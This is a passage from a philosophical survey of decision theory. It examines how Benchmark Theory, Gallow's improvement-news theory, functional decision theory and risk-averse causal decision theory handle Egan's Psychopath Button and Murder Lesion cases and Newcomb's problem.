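She should choose the act with the highest score. In Newcomb's problem the benchmark is $1,000,500 if the million is there and $500 if it is not. In either state, taking both boxes is $500 above the benchmark and taking one is $500 below it, so taking both has the higher score whatever her credences are.

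With Arntzenius's figures for Psychopath Button, the benchmark is −50 if Paul is a psychopath and 5 if he is not. Pressing is 50 below the benchmark in the first state and 5 above it in the second. Refraining is 50 above and 5 below. Therefore:

score of pressing = 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5

score of refraining = 0 × 50 + 1 × (−5) = −5

So Paul should refrain. With only two options, each option's score is half the amount by which the agent would expect it to beat the other if she chose it. Pressing and refraining both fail the test of ratifiability, but pressing fails by 89 and refraining by only 10. Benchmark Theory thus replaces a pass-or-fail test with a measure of how badly each option fails. It also differs from the evidential fallback in Schwarz's example with the black and white boxes, where it favours the white box because opening the black one would mean passing up almost a million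 dollars.

Mary's case comes out less neatly. With the credences used earlier (0.2 that she would hit, conditional on shooting, and 0.9 conditional on refraining), the scores are:

score of shooting = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3

score of refraining = 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −4

According to Benchmark Theory, Mary should shoot. But with Joyce's figures, which make a miss much worse, shooting scores −8.3 and refraining −3.9, so she should refrain. The theory therefore gives Egan's verdict on Murder Lesion only for some of the numbers his description allows. This matters less than it would in Paul's case, because intuitions about Mary's are weaker.

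Benchmark theory's verdict on Paul can change too. In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* (2013), Schwarz sets the value of pressing at −90 if Paul is a psychopath, and raises it from 10 to 100 if he is not. Suppose Paul is certain that he is a psychopath if he presses and that he is not if he refrains. Pressing then scores −45 and refraining −50, so he should press according to benchmark theory. Schwarz does not firmly share Egan's intuition, but he observes that it rests on the thought that pressing is virtually guaranteed to kill Paul. That remains true however much Paul would enjoy the outcome in which he survives. This seems a serious objection to a theory whose main advantage over CDT was its verdict on Paul.

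### Which options set the benchmark

Wedgwood himself points out a problem with averaging. People always have dreadful options that they never consider, such as giving all their money to the politician they most despise. Including these options in the average lowers the benchmarks and can reverse the ranking of the sensible options.

Schwarz shows how this affects Paul. He adds an option X, whose choice is no evidence about psychopathy, and which is worse than the other two in both states:

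| | Value if psychopath | Value if not | Relative to benchmark if psychopath | Relative to benchmark if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| X | −210 | −10 | −110 | −10 |

The benchmarks are now −100 and 0. If Paul again treats pressing as proof that he is a psychopath and refraining as proof that he is not, pressing scores 10 and refraining scores 0. By benchmark theory he should therefore press, merely because an even worse option is available.

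Wedgwood replies that before calculating the benchmarks, the agent should remove options that do not deserve to be taken seriously. He would remove any option that she is virtually certain never to choose, and any dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and is worse than it in at least one state. X is dominated, so the agent removes it, and the theory again recommends refraining. Wedgwood denies that this repair is arbitrary, because in a direct comparison a dominated option does worse than the option that dominates it, wherever the benchmark lies.

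Schwarz finds both exclusions unsatisfactory. Paul need not be certain that he will avoid X. And if Benchmark Theory were correct, it ought to rank dominated options low without help. He gives a case in which it ranks one highest. You and your twin each press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that you will both do the same. Your winnings are:

| Your choice | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
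|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The benchmarks are $40, $30 and $100. If you treat the match with your twin as certain, red scores −35, green −30 and neither −40. Green has the highest score, although you expect it to pay nothing and could get $60 for certain by pressing neither button. Wedgwood's rule removes green because pressing neither dominates it. But without green, red scores −27.50 and neither −70, so the amended theory recommends red, which you expect to pay $5.

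Schwarz also reports an objection from Rachael Briggs. If we add a state of negligible probability in which X is the best option, X is no longer dominated, but it still seems that the presence of X should not affect whether Paul presses.

The problem can arise even without bad options. If Paul has nine identical buttons, any one of which kills all psychopaths, Arntzenius's figures give benchmarks of −90 and 9 when averaged over the ten options. Pressing a given button scores 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 1 = −8.9, while refraining scores −9. Under benchmark theory, Paul should therefore press one of the buttons, though he should refrain if there is only one. No option is dominated, and the example does not require Paul to be virtually certain that he will avoid a particular button.

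In a more elaborate proposal by Wedgwood, the agent uses the average of each subset of her options as a benchmark and discards an option only if it loses on every benchmark. She repeats this until she can discard no more, and may then choose any option that remains. In the nine-button case, this would permit either pressing or refraining. Wedgwood leaves open which version is best.

Wedgwood does defend the general idea that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose an agent must choose one of three boxes. In the first of two possible states, box B contains $2,000 and the others are empty. In the second, box A contains $900, box C contains $1,800 and box B is empty. Choosing A or B gives the agent a credence of 0.9 in the second state, while choosing C gives her a credence of 0.9 in the first. In choices between two boxes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so any ranking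 of all three must reverse one of these results. Wedgwood finds this acceptable because, he argues, an agent with three options is in a different situation from an agent with two, and she only needs a ranking for the situation she is in.

That answers anyone who insists on a general ban on such reversals, but Schwarz objects only to particular ones. Adding a second, identical way of doing something should surely make no difference to whether it is worth doing.

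### Gallow's theory of improvement news

Gallow also uses the news that an act would bring, but he distinguishes two kinds. An act may indicate how good the world already is, which he agrees with other causal theorists that the agent should ignore. It may also indicate how much the act itself would improve the world, which he thinks the agent should consider.

To compare two acts, A and B, the agent supposes that she does A and works out how much better than B she would then expect A to be. She does the same for B and prefers the act with the higher result. If Paul supposes that he presses, he expects pressing to be 89 worse than refraining. If he supposes that he refrains, he expects refraining to be 10 worse than pressing. Refraining has the higher result (−10 against −89), so he should refrain. The calculation does not depend on how confident he is beforehand that he will press.

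These figures are twice the scores in Benchmark Theory. Gallow notes that, with an averaged benchmark, the two theories always agree when there are only two options. His theory therefore favours shooting on the first set of figures for Mary and refraining on Joyce's. It also favours pressing when Schwarz raises the reward for surviving to 100, since refraining is then worse news (−100) than pressing (−90).

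The theories differ when there are more than two options. Gallow compares options in pairs instead of measuring each one against a common average. The difference between the two pieces of news measures how strong a reason the agent has to prefer one option to the other. The agent lists these preferences from strongest to weakest and works down the list, striking out any preference that would complete a cycle with those she has kept. If some reasons are equally strong and their order affects the outcome, she considers the different ways of breaking the tie, within certain consistency conditions, and may choose any option that ranks first under at least one tie-break. Gallow borrowed the method from a voting system devised by Nicolaus Tideman.

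In Wedgwood's case with three boxes, the reason to prefer A to B has a strength of 1,220, compared with 900 for C over A and 200 for B over C. The agent drops the weakest preference and chooses C. Wedgwood's exclusion rule instead chooses B. It excludes A because C is never worse than A and sometimes better, and B then beats C.

On Gallow's theory, an option that beats every alternative in a pairwise comparison always ranks first. Refraining beats both pressing and X, so adding X does not change what Paul should do. Gallow also proves that adding an exact copy of an option never changes the ranking of the others, so Paul should leave all nine buttons alone. In the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, the reason to prefer either kind of smoking to abstaining has strength 8 − 1 = 7, and the two kinds tie. The agent may smoke cigars or cigarettes, as Egan thought, even though neither option is ratifiable.

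Comparing options in pairs avoids the problems caused by averaging, but some other problems remain. In Schwarz's example with the twins, Gallow's rule favours red, as the amended Benchmark Theory does. It does so because an agent who presses neither button should expect that red would have paid $140 more, while an agent who presses red should expect that pressing neither would have paid only $55 more. An agent who follows the rule therefore gives up a certain $60 for an expected $5.

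The rule can even favour a dominated act, in a case that Gallow takes from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent points to a black box or a white box and receives its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box he expected her not to choose. He is always right if she points with her left hand, but no better than chance if she points with her right. Using her right hand also costs a small fee, so whatever the boxes contain, she would do slightly better by pointing to the same box with her left. Gallow's theory nevertheless favours the right hand, because someone who uses her left is certain to have chosen the empty box. Gallow accepts this result and gives up the principle that a dominating act is always preferable. He argues that each act in this case has an alternative that the agent has some reason to prefer, so being dominated need not rule out pointing with the right hand.

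## Points on which the disagreement turns

### Refusing the button but taking both boxes

Egan hoped for a theory on which Paul should leave the button alone and the agent in Newcomb's problem should still take both boxes. Benchmark Theory and Gallow's theory give both answers, at least with Arntzenius's figures. Ahmed thinks the two answers conflict. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argued that Egan's cases refute CDT only if Newcomb's problem already does. In *Push the Button* (2012), he argued that if Paul should refrain, preferences in some other case must violate transitivity. He considered such a violation untenable and concluded that Paul should press.

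Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option* (2015), borrows the form of Ahmed's argument but concludes that the agent in Newcomb's problem should take one box. He uses another of Egan's cases, Newcomb's Firebomb, in which the opaque box certainly contains $1,000,000 and a firebomb, and the transparent box contains $1,000. If a nearly infallible predictor expected the agent to take both boxes, he has fitted a trigger so that opening the transparent box will burn the million. CDT favours taking both boxes only while the agent's credence in the trigger is below 0.001, which requires her to start out almost certain that she will take only the opaque box.

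Noonan adds a second transparent box containing $900. The predictor has fitted triggers to both transparent boxes if he expected the agent to open the $1,000 box, and to neither otherwise. The payoffs are:

| | Triggers fitted | No triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Opaque box and $900 box | $900 | $1,000,900 |
| Opaque box and $1,000 box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

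The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent can take the opaque box alone or add the $900 box, and there is no predictor. The chance of a trigger is less than one in 200 million. Everyone agrees that she should add the $900.
2. Suppose instead that the predictor is at work and she must add one of the transparent boxes. The $1,000 box pays $100 more whether or not there are triggers, but choosing it is a sign that the million will burn. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so anyone who takes both boxes there should choose the $1,000 here.
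3. With all three options open, both preferences should survive. Unless every option is irrational, the $1,000 box must be a rational choice.
4. Removing the $900 box gives Newcomb's Firebomb. Taking away an inferior option cannot make the $1,000 box a worse choice than before, so it is still rational to open it.

Ahmed's argument about the two buttons has the same structure, with the button that costs a fee in place of the $900 box. He accepts the conclusion and endorses pressing. Noonan finds it absurd that anyone should risk the million for $1,000, so he rejects taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

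A causal theorist can reject the third step. Let p be the agent's credence that she will open the $1,000 box, and suppose the predictor is always right. Her credence in the triggers is also p, and CDT uses it to value every option. Adding the $900 box is worth $1,000,900 − $1,000,000p, and adding the $1,000 box is worth $100 more. The preference from the first step disappears in equilibrium, where p is 0.001, because adding the $1,000 box and taking the opaque box alone are both worth $1,000,000, while adding the $900 box is worth only $999,900.

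Noonan insists that it should survive because, conditional on her choosing the $900, there is almost certainly no trigger. But a causal theorist doesn't value acts by such conditional credences. Noonan concedes in a note that an agent who is convinced she will open the $1,000 box must think the opaque box alone would be better for her than the $900 box. Schwarz's answer to Ahmed about the buttons relies on the same point.

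CDT can answer the argument by saying that the agent's beliefs change when her options do, but it still permits pressing the button. Theories that forbid pressing need a different defence. Wedgwood's and Gallow's theories use only credences conditional on each act, which stay the same when options are added or removed, so they cannot give this answer. On Gallow's theory, the agent prefers the opaque box alone to the $1,000 box, the $1,000 box to the $900 box, and the $900 box to the opaque box alone. When all three options are available, she drops the weakest of these preferences and takes the $900 box, although she knows that the $1,000 box would pay $100 more whatever the predictor has done.

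Wedgwood and Gallow both accept that pairwise preferences can rationally form cycles. Anyone who rejects such cycles, even when each option's value depends on evidence the agent would get by choosing it, has to endorse either pressing the button or taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If cycles are acceptable, Ahmed and Noonan have not shown that Egan's verdict against pressing the button conflicts with his verdict in favor of taking both boxes.

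Noonan himself gives a reason to distinguish the cases. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows beforehand that she will get more by taking both boxes than by taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains. Paul does not know beforehand that pressing the button will be better than refraining, since it will be better only if he is not a psychopath. Someone who takes both boxes only because she knows she will get more that way has no similar reason to press.

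Even in Newcomb's problem, Noonan doubts that doing better than you would have done otherwise is a good reason to take both boxes. He explains why, tentatively, by imagining a businessman who wants only to do better than his rival would have done in his place. If he believes the rival would have made $1 million, he has reason to turn down an easy $900,000, but no reason to prefer a $3 million deal to a $2 million one. Similarly, someone who has decided to take both boxes believes that taking one would have got her nothing. This gives her the aim of getting more than nothing, but she still believes that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box. A causal theorist will answer that if the opaque box is empty, taking it alone gets her nothing, however strongly that choice would have suggested that the box was full.

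The distinction can be built into EDT. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test that holds fixed a feature of the situation that the act indicates but does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whichever prediction is held fixed, so EDT is misleading there. In Psychopath Button, refraining is better if Paul is a psychopath, and pressing is better if he is not. If EDT's recommendation stands whenever the test gives no single answer, Paul refrains. But the test also gives no single answer in Schwarz's example with the black and white boxes, where EDT recommends the black box and its probable $2. The revised rule would make the same recommendation, a defect it would share with lexical ratificationism.

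Egan's own diagnosis is harder to turn into a rule. He complained that CDT holds the agent's initial credences fixed, which suggests valuing each act by the causal credences she would have after learning that she had done it. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, strengthens an old proof that this change turns CDT into EDT. If Mary shoots, then "if she shot, she would hit" is true exactly when she hits. So, given that she shoots, her credence in that conditional equals her credence that she hits. An agent who follows the revised rule spares Alfred, but she also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Wedgwood and Gallow avoid this result by using the conditional credences to measure how much better or worse one option is than another.

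Fusco also sketches a reply for the causal theorist. When people learn something, they normally adopt the credences they previously held conditional on it. She suggests that people may update their credences about what chances an act would bring about by a different rule. If so, Egan's appeal to anticipated credences would lose its support.

### Theories that take one box

EDT recommends not pressing the button in Psychopath Button and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so Noonan's argument does not count against it. Functional decision theory (FDT), which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) proposes as a rival to both EDT and CDT, gives the same verdicts. According to FDT, an agent should ask what would happen if her decision procedure produced one output rather than another. A good predictor in Newcomb's problem must be using something close to her procedure, so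 if her procedure produced "take one box", he would have predicted that and put in the million.

For Psychopath Button, Soares and Levinstein suppose that whether someone is a psychopath depends on how her decision procedure would respond in different circumstances. If Paul's procedure told him to press, he would be a psychopath, so he refrains. They acknowledge other ways to model the case. Psychopathy, like Mary's lesion, might instead influence his acts without depending on his procedure.

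They consider Murder Lesion underspecified, because the lesion cannot affect the choice of an agent who always follows FDT. In the version they work out, some people automatically shoot or automatically abstain, and the lesion affects which they do. FDT's advice matters only to everyone else, whose chance of having the lesion is still 0.2. With Joyce's payoffs, shooting then has an expected utility of 2, and FDT recommends it. The same reasoning would tell Paul to press if psychopathy worked like the lesion and his initial credence in it were 0.01. FDT therefore supports Egan about Paul only on a particular view of psychopathy.

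Soares and Levinstein also object to CDT's treatment of Mary because it leaves her with less utility. If shooting almost guarantees a miss and she shoots a quarter of the time, she averages about −7.5, while someone who never shoots gets 0. Two-boxers can hardly use this objection, since one-boxers also do better on average in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Levinstein admit that people who shoot in their own version may do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control, much as causal theorists explain the two-boxer's empty box.

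### What the intuition proves

Joyce gives little weight to the intuition that Mary should not shoot, because psychologists have found that people make systematic errors in judging choices, and that these errors often persist on reflection. For instance, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a perceived status quo, and they stick with projects because of money they have already spent. In Murder Lesion, refraining looks like the status quo and shooting looks like a gamble to improve on it. People facing such gambles tend to be more cautious than their beliefs and desires warrant. Joyce adds that the chance of having the lesion is hard to estimate at first, and that people who are unsure of a probability often fall back on the status quo or on the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

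Joyce supports this with a variant of his original case. Life in the country is fairly good, but Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people. If Mary kills him, the outcome is worth 0. If she does nothing, the ten die, which is worth −10. If she shoots and misses, they die and Alfred also makes life terrible, which is worth −40. Each figure is 10 lower than in the original, so no theory discussed here should change its recommendation. But Joyce finds that at least some people are no longer comfortable with not shooting.

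The variant casts some doubt on intuitions about Mary, but it also introduces ten identifiable victims, and people may feel a duty to rescue them that the utilities do not capture. A better comparison would change only what counts as doing nothing.

Psychopath Button can be changed to test whether attachment to the status quo drives people's judgement about Paul. Suppose a machine will kill all psychopaths unless Paul presses a button to stop it, and he is confident that only a psychopath would let it run. If people still think he should save himself by pressing the button, attachment to the status quo cannot explain their judgement, because the killing now happens if he does nothing. Most people probably would still think so. Joyce notes that people agree more often about Psychopath Button than about Murder Lesion, but his variant concerns only Mary, the agent in Murder Lesion.

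*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) proposes risk aversion as an explanation that does apply to Paul. It uses Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, in which an option's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility, while r(p) = p² gives less weight to improvements that are not certain.

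Solomon sets the value of pressing at −1,000 if Paul is a psychopath and 100 if he is not, with refraining worth 0. Paul's credence that he is not a psychopath is 0.95. Then:

risk-neutral value of pressing = 0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 100 = 45

risk-averse value of pressing = −1,000 + 0.95² × 1,100 = −7.25

A risk-averse causal agent does not press the button, even though she ignores what pressing would reveal about her. A causal theorist who considers risk aversion rational can adopt this version of CDT and accept the intuition that pressing is wrong. One who considers it irrational can dismiss the intuition as a familiar mistake. Solomon does not choose between these responses.

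The explanation depends heavily on the figures. On Arntzenius's, Paul's initial credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, so the risk-averse value of pressing is −100 + 0.99² × 110 = 7.8, and Paul should still press. He should refrain only if r reduces the weight of a 99% chance of survival to below about 0.91. Deliberation does not remove the difficulty. On Solomon's figures, Paul thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath even if he refrains, which is enough to make a risk-averse agent settle on refraining. That chance is zero on Arntzenius's figures, so if Paul settles on refraining, pressing looks like a certain gain of 10, and risk aversion cannot reduce the value of a certain gain.

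A comparison with Ahmed's button B also counts against risk aversion as the full explanation. Before Paul decides, Egan's button carries the same risk of death as button B, but pressing B is no evidence of psychopathy. If people would press B and refuse Egan's, they must be responding to what pressing Egan's button would be evidence of. An experiment could test this by giving both buttons the same initial risk and varying only the correlation between pressing and psychopathy. If people still answered differently about the two buttons, that would show that the correlation matters to them, though not that it should.

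MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, suggests that the intuitions about Susan and Paul could both be reasonable if people should account for their uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. A simple way to do this is to weight each theory's estimate of the difference in value between two acts by one's credence in that theory. For Paul, CDT favours pressing by 8.9 and EDT favours refraining by 89, so he should refrain unless his credence in CDT is above 10/11, or about 0.91. With the invented figures for Susan, CDT favours smoking by 1 and EDT favours abstaining by 29, so she should smoke only if her credence in CDT is above about 0.97. Someone uncertain enough to refrain from pressing would therefore also abstain from smoking. The approach matches both intuitions only if smoking is worth more to Susan, or the evidence against it is weaker,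 than these figures assume.

### Whether the starting beliefs make sense

Joyce also argues that no perfectly rational free agent could hold the credences Mary starts with in Egan's case. Shooting initially has the higher causal expected utility for Mary, but she thinks she is unlikely to shoot. If she were perfectly rational, she would already know that shooting has the higher expected utility. If she also thought of herself as free to do what she judges best, she would not expect to refrain.

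Schwarz makes a similar point about Paul. Suppose CDT is right and tells him to press. If he knew he was rational, he would expect to press, so he could have Egan's starting credences only if he doubted his own rationality. Schwarz questions whether the norms for ideally rational agents apply straightforwardly to someone like that. He compares Paul to someone who never makes mistakes in finding prime factors but believes that she often does. It isn't obvious how confident she should be in her latest answer.

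Joyce's argument does not make Egan's description incoherent. Paul can have a low credence that he will press if he thinks, as Egan does, that pressing is irrational, or if he expects to lose his nerve. The argument assumes an agent who knows that he maximises causal expected utility, and that assumption is part of what Egan disputes. A theory of rational choice should also guide people who doubt that they will follow it. Still, the objection means that Egan cannot present pressing as the considered choice of an agent who knows that she maximises causal expected utility and whose credence that she will press is still 0.011.

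Joyce thinks the same concern about freedom explains why people resist his verdict when the correlation is extreme. If nearly everyone with the lesion shoots and nearly everyone without it refrains, it is hard to imagine that Mary has a choice. If she doesn't have one, CDT does not apply to her case. This is less of a problem in Psychopath Button, where it is easy to imagine that a person's free choice reflects their character.

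Another defence of CDT is that Egan applies the theory to one situation and judges its advice in another. According to this defence, CDT's advice to press is based on Paul's credence of 0.01 that he is a psychopath, while the thought that pressing would be suicidal assumes that he has settled on pressing and has a credence of 0.9. Paul can't have both credences at once. But he can have a credence of 0.01 and also a credence of 0.9 conditional on his pressing, which is all Egan needs. The charge of inconsistency therefore succeeds only against readers who imagine that Paul has already decided to press.

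### Whether Paul chooses an act or an intention

If Paul's options are intentions, CDT may be able to recommend that he not press the button. One argument for treating options as intentions is that people can be wrong about which acts they can perform, but presumably know which intentions they can form. An intention also settles what someone will do unless she reconsiders it.

Suppose Paul has the sensible habit of reconsidering an intention when much more is at stake than when he formed it, and of keeping it when much less is. With Arntzenius's figures, he first intends to press because pressing seems better than refraining by 8.9. He then thinks that he is probably a psychopath and that pressing would be worse by 89, so he reconsiders and decides to refrain. Pressing now looks better again, but only by 10, and he decided to refrain when his life seemed to be at stake, so he keeps that intention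 and does not press. If he foresees all this, he has no reason to form the first intention, since it would lead to the same act with some wasted effort. So according to CDT he should intend to refrain from the start.

This gets closer to Egan's verdict than Joyce does, without changing CDT's formula, but it depends mostly on Paul's habit of not reconsidering. Once Paul intends to refrain, CDT still ranks pressing above refraining, and he refrains only because he does not reopen the question. A defender can reply that people seldom decide whether to reconsider, so CDT, as a theory of decisions, need not assess the habit. But if Paul does consider whether to reopen the question, CDT applies to that decision too, and the instability may return.

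The proposal is also less helpful in Mary's case. On the first set of figures, shooting looks better by 5.2 when she forms the intention to shoot and worse by 6 afterwards. Because these stakes are about the same, the habit allows her either to reconsider or to shoot.
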